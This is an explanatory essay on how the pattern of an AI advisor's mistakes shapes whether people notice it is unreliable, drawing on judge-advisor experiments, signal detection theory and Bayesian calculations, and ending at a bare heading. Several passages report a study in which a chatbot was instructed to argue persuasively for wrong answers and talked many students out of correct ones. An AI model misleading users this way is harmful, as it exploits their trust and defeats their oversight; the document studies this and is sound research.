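# How the pattern of an AI advisor's mistakes affects whether people notice it is unreliable

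## What does it mean to notice that an AI advisor is unreliable?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Doctors get such recommendations when they read scans, as do banks when they assess credit, and people who consult a chatbot before deciding what to do are in much the same position. All these systems make mistakes. Leaving the final decision to a person guards against those mistakes only to the extent that the person can tell when the advice is bad. That depends both on how often the advisor is wrong and on its error pattern, which covers which cases the mistakes fall on, when they occur, which way they lean, and whether the person would have made the same ones.

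An insurance clerk might have two AI advisors that help decide which claims to pay, each wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. One makes its mistakes at random, on claims with nothing in common that the clerk can see. The other is wrong on all 10 claims from abroad and right on the other 90. Which advisor would the clerk recognize as unreliable first?

Which advisor the clerk finds unreliable first depends on what the clerk knows. If the clerk learns how each claim turned out and thinks of foreign claims as a kind, it is reasonable to expect the advisor that fails on foreign claims to be noticed first, because four failures in a row on the same sort of paperwork are hard to put down to bad luck. But if the clerk is never told the right answers and knows nothing about foreign invoices, the advisor with scattered mistakes may be noticed sooner, because some of its mistakes fall on claims the clerk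 could have settled unaided, while the other advisor's mistakes all fall on claims the clerk can't judge. A clerk who never handles a foreign claim will see no mistakes from the foreign-claims advisor and may think it perfect.

### The advice experiment

Psychologists study questions like this with the judge-advisor system, an experimental design they first used with human advisors. A participant judges a case, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. The experimenter controls the advice and so knows which pieces are wrong.

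Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a version with chatbots. In the first of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

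When someone ends up with an AI advisor's wrong answer, only an answer recorded before the advice can show whether they followed the advisor or already thought so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision first and four showed the advice together with the case, with some papers using both arrangements. Researchers still disagree about how to score people whose first answer was the same wrong answer the AI then gave. One scheme counts this as relying too much on the AI, and another excludes it because the advice changed nothing. There is also some reason for caution about the whole literature, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI.

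In some experiments, people get feedback, meaning that they learn the correct answer after deciding. Without it, they can check the advice only against what they already know, which can be enough to notice that an advisor is unreliable. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe how people judge an advisor by the cases they are sure of and rate it lower if it contradicts them there. When people are unsure, a disagreement is ambiguous because either side could be wrong, and those whom the advisor persuades count its advice as right. Feedback removes this ambiguity and also shows people their own mistakes, so they can compare the advisor's accuracy with their own. Outside the laboratory, as Jones and colleagues point out, feedback often comes late, is hard to interpret because an outcome such as a failed job application has many possible causes,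 or never comes at all.

### Catching, noticing, trusting, relying

Noticing that an advisor is unreliable means concluding that it is wrong more often than one had assumed, which is different from catching an error, or recognising that one piece of advice is wrong. By this definition, a clerk who expects one mistake in ten and finds one in ten has no unreliability to notice, because the advisor is wrong only as often as the clerk assumed.

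Catching an AI advisor's errors may not be enough for a person to notice that it is unreliable, as the experiment that Jones and colleagues ran without feedback suggests. When the model disagreed with students in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Students therefore resisted a fair number of false claims, though some may have stuck to their answers out of stubbornness rather than because they caught an error. On the fifth question, the always-wrong model persuaded 89% of students and the always-right model 90%, so whatever students had learned about the individual claims did not make them warier of the model's next piece of advice.

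A clerk who sees only a monthly tally of wrong payments can also learn that the advisor is unreliable without ever catching it in a mistake. People can notice that something is wrong without knowing why. In a review of how people manage the errors of automated systems, McBride, Rogers and Fisk separate detecting an error from understanding it and from correcting it. The students who got feedback on the always-wrong chatbot had clearly detected a problem, but they rated honest error and deliberate misdirection about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, even though the model had been instructed to mislead them.

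Trust and reliance are also distinct from these notions. Trust is an attitude towards the advisor, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of much of this vocabulary, describes trust as guiding reliance, particularly when a system is too complicated to understand completely. But the connection is fairly loose. The students with feedback followed the always-wrong chatbot on 61% of final questions, yet later rated their willingness to follow it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. The final question was the one each student had been least sure of, so some would have switched anyway (the researchers put that chance at about 40%), and by design the advice on it was as likely to be right as wrong. But with only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so a student who had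 fully taken in the chatbot's record would have picked the opposite of what it advised. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed the same split outside any scoring scheme. They complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See's older terms, misuse and disuse, describe similar errors with automation in general. Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an advisor and how often it is right. Good calibration on its own is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

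### Telling wrong advice from right

Suppose we want to measure how well a person spots bad advice from an advisor that gives 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong. The person overrides 12 of the 20 wrong pieces (60%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%).

Signal detection theory answers by separating two things that both affect those percentages: how well the person tells wrong advice from right, and how ready the person is to override advice of any kind. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs. The idea is that each piece of advice leaves the person with some degree of suspicion. Wrong advice tends to arouse more of it than right advice, but the two overlap, like two bell curves set partly on top of each other. The person overrides whenever the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written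 d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. To get it, one converts each percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it (the function z) and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

A d′ of zero would mean that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. A second number, c, measures the position of the threshold. It is minus half the sum of the same two values, which here gives about 0.5. With this coding, a positive c means that the person leans towards leaving advice alone.

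The person in the example overrode 20 pieces of advice in all. We can conclude very little from that number alone, as a comparison with three other imaginary people shows. For the last column, we assume that each question has two possible answers, so overriding wrong advice gives the right one.

| Person | Overrides of wrong advice (of 20) | Overrides of right advice (of 80) | All overrides | d′ | Right final answers (of 100) |
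|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1.53 | 84 |
| Overrides at random | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 68 |
| Sharper eye | 16 | 4 | 20 | 2.49 | 92 |
| Similar eye to the example, more suspicious | 17 | 24 | 41 | 1.56 | 73 |

Three of the four people have the same override rate, but their scores differ by as much as 24 right answers. The random overrider is perfectly calibrated in the overall sense, following 80% of the advice from an advisor that is right 80% of the time, but does worse than someone who accepts everything and gets 80. The suspicious person catches the most errors of anyone in the table and also finishes below 80. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test that counts only caught errors "rewards suspicion", and proposes placing true but surprising statements among the errors. The paper also notes that when a test has only a handful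 of errors, people often catch all or none of them, which makes d′ infinite, so researchers add half a case to each count before they calculate it.

Real people can look vigilant in just this misleading way. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets published between 2019 and 2024, with over 41,000 decisions on skin lesions, deepfakes, hotel reviews and the like. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. That is impressive until one sees that they adopted its right advice only 34% of the time, and so rejected 66% of that as well. Put through the formula, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4. Mostly people were just sticking to their first answer. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the success, where the example above counts overriding wrong advice. The choice leaves d′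 unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

In signal detection terms, what the insurance clerk gains by noticing that an advisor is unreliable depends on the pattern of its mistakes. A clerk who learns only that the scattered advisor is wrong a tenth of the time can only become more willing to override all of its advice, which moves the threshold but leaves d′ unchanged. A clerk who works out that the other advisor fails on foreign claims can then tell its wrong advice from its right advice, and can decide those ten claims some other way while following the advisor on the other ninety.

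### Five ways in which mistakes can differ

In the 2006 dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez complained that research on reliability had mainly looked at the error rate and had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time. An error pattern can vary along five dimensions.

Frequency is the error rate. It limits how quickly anyone could notice that the advisor is unreliable, since even an observer who knew every right answer would typically need well over a hundred cases to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one with much confidence. Place is the kind of case in which the mistakes occur. If they are concentrated in one kind, that kind is the advisor's error region, as foreign claims were above. The region's boundary can also be gradual. In the ship-navigation experiments of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers programmed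 the aid to err more often as the problems got harder, reasoning that real automation probably does the same.

Timing is when the mistakes come, for instance in the first week or after a long good run. Direction is which way they tend to go. An advisor that looks for something can give a false alarm, reporting it when it is absent, or a miss, failing to report it when it is present. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a 2021 experiment with an automated mine detector, varied the direction of errors while keeping their frequency the same. The detector made 17 errors per 100 trials in both conditions, with 6 false alarms and 11 misses in one, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in the other. Where the advice is a number, such as an exam mark, the corresponding fault is a constant bias, meaning that the number is consistently too high or consistently too low.

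The fifth dimension is how much the advisor's mistakes overlap with the user's own. When the advisor makes the same mistake the user would have made on a case, the two agree, and nobody has a reason to look again. Overlap depends on both the advisor and the user, so the same advisor can have a different error pattern for a novice than for an expert.

The word "systematic" causes much confusion because writers use it for at least two of these dimensions. It can mean that mistakes fall on one kind of case, or that they lean one way on all cases. An advisor that misjudges only foreign claims and an advisor that marks every essay five points too low are both systematically wrong, but there is no reason to expect people to notice them equally easily. Errors can also be called systematic because they have a consistent cause. For example, a quirk of the pixels may make an image classifier fail on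 certain photographs every time. An engineer would call those errors systematic, but to a user who cannot see the quirk they are scattered, because nothing visible predicts them, and the user's view is the one that matters for noticing.

### What the experiments measure

The most direct measure of over-reliance is how often people accept wrong advice, and 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report some version of it. Eight report how often people agree with the AI, and eight report how often they switch to its answer, but neither measure shows whether the advice was correct. Experimenters can also ask people to estimate the advisor's accuracy, rate their trust in it, or bid money to use it.

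These measures often disagree, partly because some are noisy but also because they measure different things. A rating reflects a person's overall impression of the advisor, whereas the decision to accept a piece of advice depends as much on how little the person knows about that case as on the advisor's record. A bid for the advisor's help depends on how well the person would do alone. Someone who would be wrong half the time has good reason to pay for an advisor that is wrong 30% of the time. Agreement rises when the user and the advisor happen to think alike, even if the advice had no influence. Several well-known experiments on "algorithm aversion" had people choose once between an algorithm and a human. Steyvers and Kumar object that such a choice cannot show whether people would use the advice selectively if they decided case by case.

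How much people say they trust an advisor can differ widely from how much they follow it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who said they trusted the AI more did follow it more, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. Within the separate explanation conditions, the correlation was negative. A fall in people's ratings of an advisor therefore does not show that they have stopped taking its advice, and it is unsafe to infer one measure from the other.

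## How much evidence would an ideal observer need?

We can call someone slow to notice an unreliable advisor only if we know how quickly anyone could have noticed. Statisticians study such questions by imagining an ideal observer, a user who remembers every case and changes their mind exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The worked examples below are calculations, not experimental results.

### Evidence from a single case

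Suppose a user gets feedback on every case and wants to know whether an advisor is right 95% of the time, as its maker claims, or only 80%. A mistake is four times as likely if the advisor is right 80% of the time, because its error rate is then 20% rather than 5%. This ratio is called a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so it is weak evidence that the maker's claim is true.

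Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the user multiplies the odds that the advisor is the weaker one by the likelihood ratio after each case, which is 4 for a mistake and 0.84 for a right answer. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and then sees three mistakes and six right answers reaches odds of 4³ × 0.84⁶, or about 23 to 1 in favour of the weaker advisor. It takes about eight right answers to offset one mistake.

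To find out how fast the odds move on average, it helps to take logarithms, because the evidence from separate cases then adds up instead of multiplying. If the advisor is really wrong with probability q, and the user is comparing that with a supposed error rate of p, then

expected evidence per case = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The first term is the evidence from a mistake, weighted by how often mistakes happen, and the second does the same for right answers. Statisticians call the sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats when using natural logarithms. For an advisor that is wrong 20% of the time when the maker claims 5%, the divergence is 0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172, or about 0.14 nats per case. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Dividing 3.0 by 0.14 gives about 21 cases.

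*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the procedure of updating after each observation and stopping once the evidence passes a preset limit. No method can do much better, and *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a very general version of this result. If the user wants at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever wrongly judging a good advisor unreliable, the average number of cases needed is at least ln 20 divided by the expected evidence per case, whatever the method.

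The average is therefore at least 21 cases. In this example it is nearer 25, because a single mistake shifts the odds so much that they usually overshoot 20 to 1. The number also depends heavily on luck. About a quarter of ideal observers would see three mistakes in their first nine cases and could stop there. Confirming that an advisor is good takes longer than exposing the bad one. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, an ideal observer needs about 32 cases to reach 20 to 1 in its favour, because each right answer shifts the odds only slightly.

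### How people compare when they get feedback

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks of ten cases each. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. After every case, the participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right on the next one.

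The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark that treats a person's starting belief as a tally of imaginary past cases. Someone who expects 80% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten cases, starts with eight right and two wrong. One real mistake makes the tally eight right out of eleven, so the estimate should fall to about 73%. On average, participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the benchmark, which in this example would leave them at 76%. In the earlier comparison of 80% with 95%, a user who gave each case half its proper weight would need 43 cases instead of 21.

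Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback, so the typical person does not always move halfway. Among the estimates that did change, the average response was 0.949 of the Bayesian step, which is close to ideal. That average probably overstates somewhat how well people update, because it excludes the times they failed to respond. But an unchanged estimate may hide a small change of mind that the person did not bother to enter on a 100-point scale. A user who responds this way could show no visible reaction to several failures and then revise sharply.

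### When nobody supplies the right answers

Without feedback, the user can count only the mistakes they recognise. Suppose they recognise a quarter of them and never think a right answer is wrong. An advisor with a 20% error rate then has a visible error rate of 5%, and one with a 5% error rate has a visible rate of 1.25%. Each recognised mistake still multiplies the odds by four, but these occur only a quarter as often. The expected evidence drops to about 0.033 nats per case, so the user needs about 92 cases.

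The table gives the minimum average number of cases an ideal observer needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a claimed accuracy of 95% when the advisor is less accurate than that.

| True accuracy | Evidence per case with feedback (nats) | Cases with feedback | Cases if the user recognises a quarter of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.556 | 5 | 24 |
| 80% | 0.140 | 21 | 92 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 145 | 610 |
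| 94% | 0.001 | 3,020 | 12,600 |

Users can tell almost at once that an advisor is unreliable if it is wrong 40% of the time. But if it is wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as its maker claims, a user who consults it once a day could take months to notice, even with perfect feedback.

The last column also understates how many cases are needed, because real users sometimes suspect correct advice. If our user recognises a quarter of the mistakes but also wrongly flags one right answer in 20, they will suspect 9% of the 80% advisor's answers and 6% of the 95% advisor's. Because these rates are so close, telling the two advisors apart takes about 430 cases instead of 92.

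In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. In 13% of all cases, it was wrong while the person's own first answer was right, so people were in a position to recognise a little over half of its mistakes. But in another 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, so anyone who blamed the AI for every disagreement would have been mistaken more often than not. Agreement cannot safely replace feedback either, because the user and the AI may both be wrong.

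If the user recognises none of the mistakes, no number of cases is enough to distinguish the two advisors. Both have a visible error rate of zero, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never change. The clerk who knows nothing about foreign invoices is in this position when using the advisor that makes mistakes only on foreign claims.

A user who recognises some mistakes can also be unable to tell whether the advisor is reliable, if they do not know what share of mistakes they recognise. Suppose a user spots a mistake in 5% of cases. The advisor may be wrong 20% of the time while the user catches a quarter of its mistakes, or it may be wrong 5% of the time while the user catches them all. Agrawal and colleagues show that when several innocent explanations are possible, the number of cases needed to rule them out depends on the one closest to the truth. Here the innocent explanation,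 a 5% error rate, fits the observations perfectly, so the expected evidence against it is zero. To distinguish the two possibilities, the user must find out what share of mistakes they catch, which usually means getting the right answers for at least some cases.

### Scattered mistakes and mistakes in one region

The clerk's two advisors are each wrong in 10 of every 100 claims. One makes scattered mistakes, while the other is wrong on every foreign claim and right on the rest. If one claim in ten is foreign and claims arrive independently, each advisor has a 10% chance of being wrong on the next claim, whatever came before. Their records of right and wrong answers would therefore be statistically the same. A clerk who gets feedback and only counts mistakes would learn the overall error rate equally fast with either advisor, and would need about 145 claims to distinguish a 10% error rate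 from a 5% one.

A clerk who also writes down what kind of claim each one was can learn something else, and learn it much sooner. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of claim, and the clerk wonders whether the mistakes are scattered or whether the advisor always fails on one kind and never elsewhere. A mistake on a foreign claim is ten times as likely if foreign claims are the error region as it is if 10% of all advice is wrong at random. A right answer on any other claim is 10/9 times as likely. The clerk did not know in advance which of the ten kinds to suspect, and has to pay for that with a factor of one tenth. After two mistakes on foreign claims and seven right answers elsewhere, the odds in favour of an error region are

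0.1 × 10² × (10/9)⁷ ≈ 21 to 1

The clerk needs about 16 claims on average to get that far. An ideal observer could therefore work out where the mistakes are long before a simple count of errors could show whether the error rate was 10% or 5%. Considering many kinds of claim adds little to the evidence needed, because the extra evidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of kinds, so a thousand candidates require three times as much extra evidence as ten. The calculation assumes that "foreign claim" was on the clerk's list to begin with. Experiments are needed to find out whether people think of the right categories.

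Users can speed up the search by choosing which cases to try. Software testers do this with conventional programs, where the inputs that cause failures tend to cluster. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the tester generates a few random inputs and runs the one farthest from everything that has already passed. Similarly, the clerk can try one claim of each kind, which is certain to expose the region within ten claims, whereas ten random claims would expose it only 65% of the time. If the mistakes are scattered, the chance of meeting one in ten claims is 65% however the clerk picks them.

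### When each user sees only one kind of case

So far one clerk has handled every kind of claim, but many people specialise and so see only some of the advisor's work. Suppose an advisor with a 10% error rate serves ten users, each in a different speciality with an equal share of the cases. If its mistakes are scattered randomly, each user has an 88% chance of encountering at least one within 20 cases (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all its mistakes are in one speciality, nine of the users will never encounter one, however long they use the advisor, and the tenth will get a wrong answer every time.

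In both arrangements the average user meets two mistakes in 20 cases, so a survey that reported only the average would not distinguish them. The nine lucky users have good reason to trust the advisor. For each of them, 20 flawless cases favour a 95% accurate advisor over an 80% accurate one by about 31 to 1, and the advisor is perfect within their own speciality. They go wrong only if they vouch for it to the tenth user. After a handful of cases, the tenth user knows that the advisor is useless for their speciality, but cannot tell whether it is just as bad for everyone.

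People can overcome this by pooling what they have seen. If the mistakes were scattered and all users were equally ready to complain, the chance that the first three complaints would all come from the same speciality would be 1 in 100. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, used this idea in a sequential test that compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the users. They tried it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. When set to flag any group whose share of the reports was more than twice its share of the vaccinations, versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 69 reports.

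The statistical problem is much the same for AI advisors as for vaccines, and so is the main weakness, which is that a group can dominate the complaints because its members complain more readily. The reports alone cannot rule that out. With AI advisors, a further difficulty is that people can report only the mistakes they recognise. Dai and colleagues also point out that when two groups suffer to the same degree relative to their size, the test detects the larger one first, so problems in a rare speciality may take longer to detect.

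### What knowing the region is worth

Suppose the clerk can settle any claim correctly by checking it personally, but has time to check only 100 of every 1,000 claims. The advisor will be wrong on 100 of the 1,000. If the mistakes all fall on foreign claims and the clerk knows it, checking those 100 claims avoids every mistake. If the mistakes are scattered, any 100 claims the clerk picks will contain about 10 of them, and about 90 will get through. To avoid every scattered mistake, the clerk would have to check all 1,000 claims, and the advisor would save no work.

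Real error regions seldom have such sharp boundaries. If the advisor were wrong on half of the foreign claims and about 5.6% of the rest, its overall error rate would still be 10%. Checking the foreign claims would then remove half of the mistakes, five times as many as checking the same number of claims at random.

The benefit also depends on the user being better than the advisor inside the region. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, explore this in a theoretical model with two equally common kinds of case. The average loss, their measure of error, is 0.75 for the person alone and 0.50 for the algorithm alone. The person gives their own judgement a weight of 25% where the algorithm is better and 75% where it is worse. When the algorithm's losses on the two kinds are 0.35 and 0.65, and the person's are 1.00 and 0.50, their combined loss is 0.53,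 slightly worse than the algorithm alone. When the differences are larger, with losses of 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm and 1.15 and 0.35 for the person, their combined loss is 0.45, which is better than either alone. The averages and weights are the same in both versions, so the whole gain comes from the errors being more concentrated.

A person who relies on the advisor in the wrong region can do worse than either would alone. In another version of the example, the person gives their own judgement 90% weight where it is poor and 10% where it is good, and the combined loss rises to 0.79. Concentrated errors therefore help only users who know where the errors fall.

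### Where the ideal observer's advantages run out

The figure of 21 cases assumes a user who begins undecided between two exact error rates. A user who starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the maker's claim needs about 43 cases to reach 20 to 1 against it. Most users also have no second error rate in mind and only wonder whether the advisor is worse than it should be. Agrawal and colleagues show that good tests exist for many open questions of this kind. But the number of cases needed grows without limit as the true accuracy approaches the claimed one, so no trial period, however long, is guaranteed to expose every advisor that falls short.

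The calculations also assume that the advisor's accuracy does not change. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for 50 cases, and then an update reduces its accuracy to 80%. By then the observer has about 4.7 nats of evidence in its favour. If they keep adding new cases to the old total, they will need about 55 more to reach 20 to 1 against it, instead of the 21 they would need without the earlier evidence. Discounting old cases would help, but the observer would then learn more slowly about an advisor that has not changed. Even without an update, the assumption fails for a chatbot that people use for many purposes, since its accuracy varies with the task. Participants in the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues still carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A final estimate ten points higher on one task went with a starting estimate about three points higher on the next,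 although the tasks had little in common.

Mistakes are not independent when similar cases arrive in batches. If ten foreign claims arrive together and the advisor gets them all wrong, a clerk who treats each mistake as separate evidence will multiply the odds that the advisor is unreliable by 4¹⁰, or more than a million, even if all ten mistakes stem from one unfamiliar form. In the weeks between batches, the same clerk will grow confident in the advisor only because no foreign claims have come in.

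Limited or selective memory can also lead an observer to condemn a reliable advisor. An observer with a complete record has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against an advisor that really is right 95% of the time. Someone who remembers only the last nine cases, and condemns the advisor whenever three of them were wrong, will eventually condemn this advisor too. Any particular run of nine has less than a 1% chance of looking that bad, but given enough cases, one will. A user who remembers every mistake but only half of the right answers will estimate the same advisor's error rate at 9.5%, and will conclude that it is unreliable even though it is as accurate as its maker claimed.

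## Do people notice a bad advisor when no one tells them the right answers?

An ideal observer who recognises only a quarter of an advisor's mistakes will still eventually work out that it is unreliable. The chatbot study by Jones and colleagues is the closest test of whether real people can do this with a modern AI advisor. Without feedback, students found the always-wrong model as persuasive as the always-right one, but how much we can conclude from this depends on the details of the study's four experiments.

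### Four conversations and a fifth

The researchers wrote 30 questions that people find hard and like to argue about. One is what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool. The level goes down, but only 19% of students in a pilot test got this right. In the first experiment, students averaged 49% on the full set, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin.

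For the first four conversations, the researchers picked questions that each student felt sure about, two that the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. Average confidence in these answers was 91%. The student felt very unsure about the fifth question, where average confidence was 21%. In every group, the model argued for the student's answer in two of the first four conversations and against it in the other two. The persuasion figures count only conversations in which the model argued against the student's answer.

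The 123 students in the first experiment got feedback after each conversation, which made them warier of a bad model. Between the first conversation and the fourth, the always-wrong model's success rate at persuading students fell from 56% to 35%, and the half-right model's fell from 77% to 54%, while the always-right model's rose from 80% to 95%. In the fifth conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded 61% of students, more than in the fourth because students had less confidence in their own answers. The half-right model persuaded 80% and the always-right model 95%. The gap between the always-wrong and always-right models is too large to put down to chance, but the half-right model's rate is not clearly different from either.

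The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students and no feedback. This time the models' success did not change systematically over the first four conversations, and in the fifth they persuaded 89%, 88% and 90%.

Since these two experiments took place at different times, something other than feedback could have caused the difference. The third experiment ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made the model's task harder, because the last question was now the one the student had been most confidently right about (95% confidence on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the model that had been right until then talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the always-wrong model. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Across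 both groups without feedback, 44% of students were talked out of their correct answer.

About half of the students in the third experiment saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" recommending an answer, instead of having a conversation with it. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but feedback had a similar effect in both groups, as the table shows. Students could apparently learn how far to trust the assistant without any rapport or argument.

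The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the last round, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
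| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The 263 people taking advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. For 123 of them, the advisor was another participant told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. A good record raised the model's success on the last question from 55% to 90%, but made no clear difference for human advisors.

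Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI as more consistent than a person, and so treat its past record as a better guide to its future advice. Alternatively, the human advisors may have undermined their good records by explaining themselves badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The ratings fit this second explanation fairly well. People thought that always-right human and AI advisors had made similarly few errors (2.8 and 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but said they would be less likely to follow the human in real life (4.3, compared with 5.4 for the AI).

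### Doubting the claim but not the chatbot

At first, the students without feedback accepted true claims more readily than false ones. In the first conversation of the second experiment, before the model had a track record, it persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Across the first conversations of all four experiments, the figures were 82% and 60%. In the last conversations of the three experiments where the final claim could be either true or false, the figures were closer, at 81% and 78%.

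The difference seems to be mainly due to how confident people were at the start. Jones and colleagues pooled these conversations and estimated that true claims had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success in talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its estimated success in talking people out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. A plausible explanation is that people who are confidently right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge to test the model's claims.

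Hearing the model argue for its answer also mattered. In the third experiment, students without feedback were no more likely to accept a true one-line hint than a false one in the first four rounds (25% against 32%), so the wrong answers did not seem implausible without an argument. In conversation, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it had to defend a wrong answer. One question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. But it never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Because concessions were rare overall, they explain only a small part of the advantage for true claims.

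People can catch some errors without feedback, but mostly on questions where they already know the answer and least need an advisor. Their confidence is also a poor guide to whether they know the answer. The students were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Even a student who felt certain therefore had good reason to wonder who was mistaken when the model disagreed.

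This may be why students who doubted a claim did not come to doubt the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. The third experiment gives one hint that some students were starting to tell good models from bad. Without feedback, the gap in persuasion between the two models was barely visible in the first conversation and widened over the next three. But most of the widening came from the always-right model, whose success rate rose to 100% in a sample of only 18 conversations, and its advantage was gone by the last question.

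Even an ideal observer would have learned little from those conversations. In the second experiment, students resisted 47% of the always-wrong model's claims when it disagreed with them, and 17% of the always-right model's. If a student knew these rates, each claim they resisted would multiply the odds that the model was the always-wrong one by 2.8, and each claim they accepted would multiply those odds by 0.64. On average, a disagreement would provide about 0.24 nats of evidence. The first four conversations contained only two disagreements, enough on average to move even odds to about 1.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about a dozen disagreements, or about 25 conversations. With feedback, the same four conversations would be strong evidence that the model was unreliable, because a model that is right 95% of the time would make four mistakes in a row only about once in 160,000 tries.

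The design of the study also removed a clue that people might otherwise have used. Suppose that on two-choice questions a user is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 56%, so they could eventually tell the two apart by counting agreements. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people do use agreement in this way and give it more weight when they feel confident. This works as long as the user's and the advisor's mistakes are independent. But a user who is right only half the time will agree with every advisor on 50% of questions, regardless of the advisor's accuracy.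 The students were right about half the time, and the researchers had fixed the number of agreements at two out of four in every group, so anyone judging the model by how often it agreed with them could not have told the always-right version from the always-wrong one.

### Trust starts high

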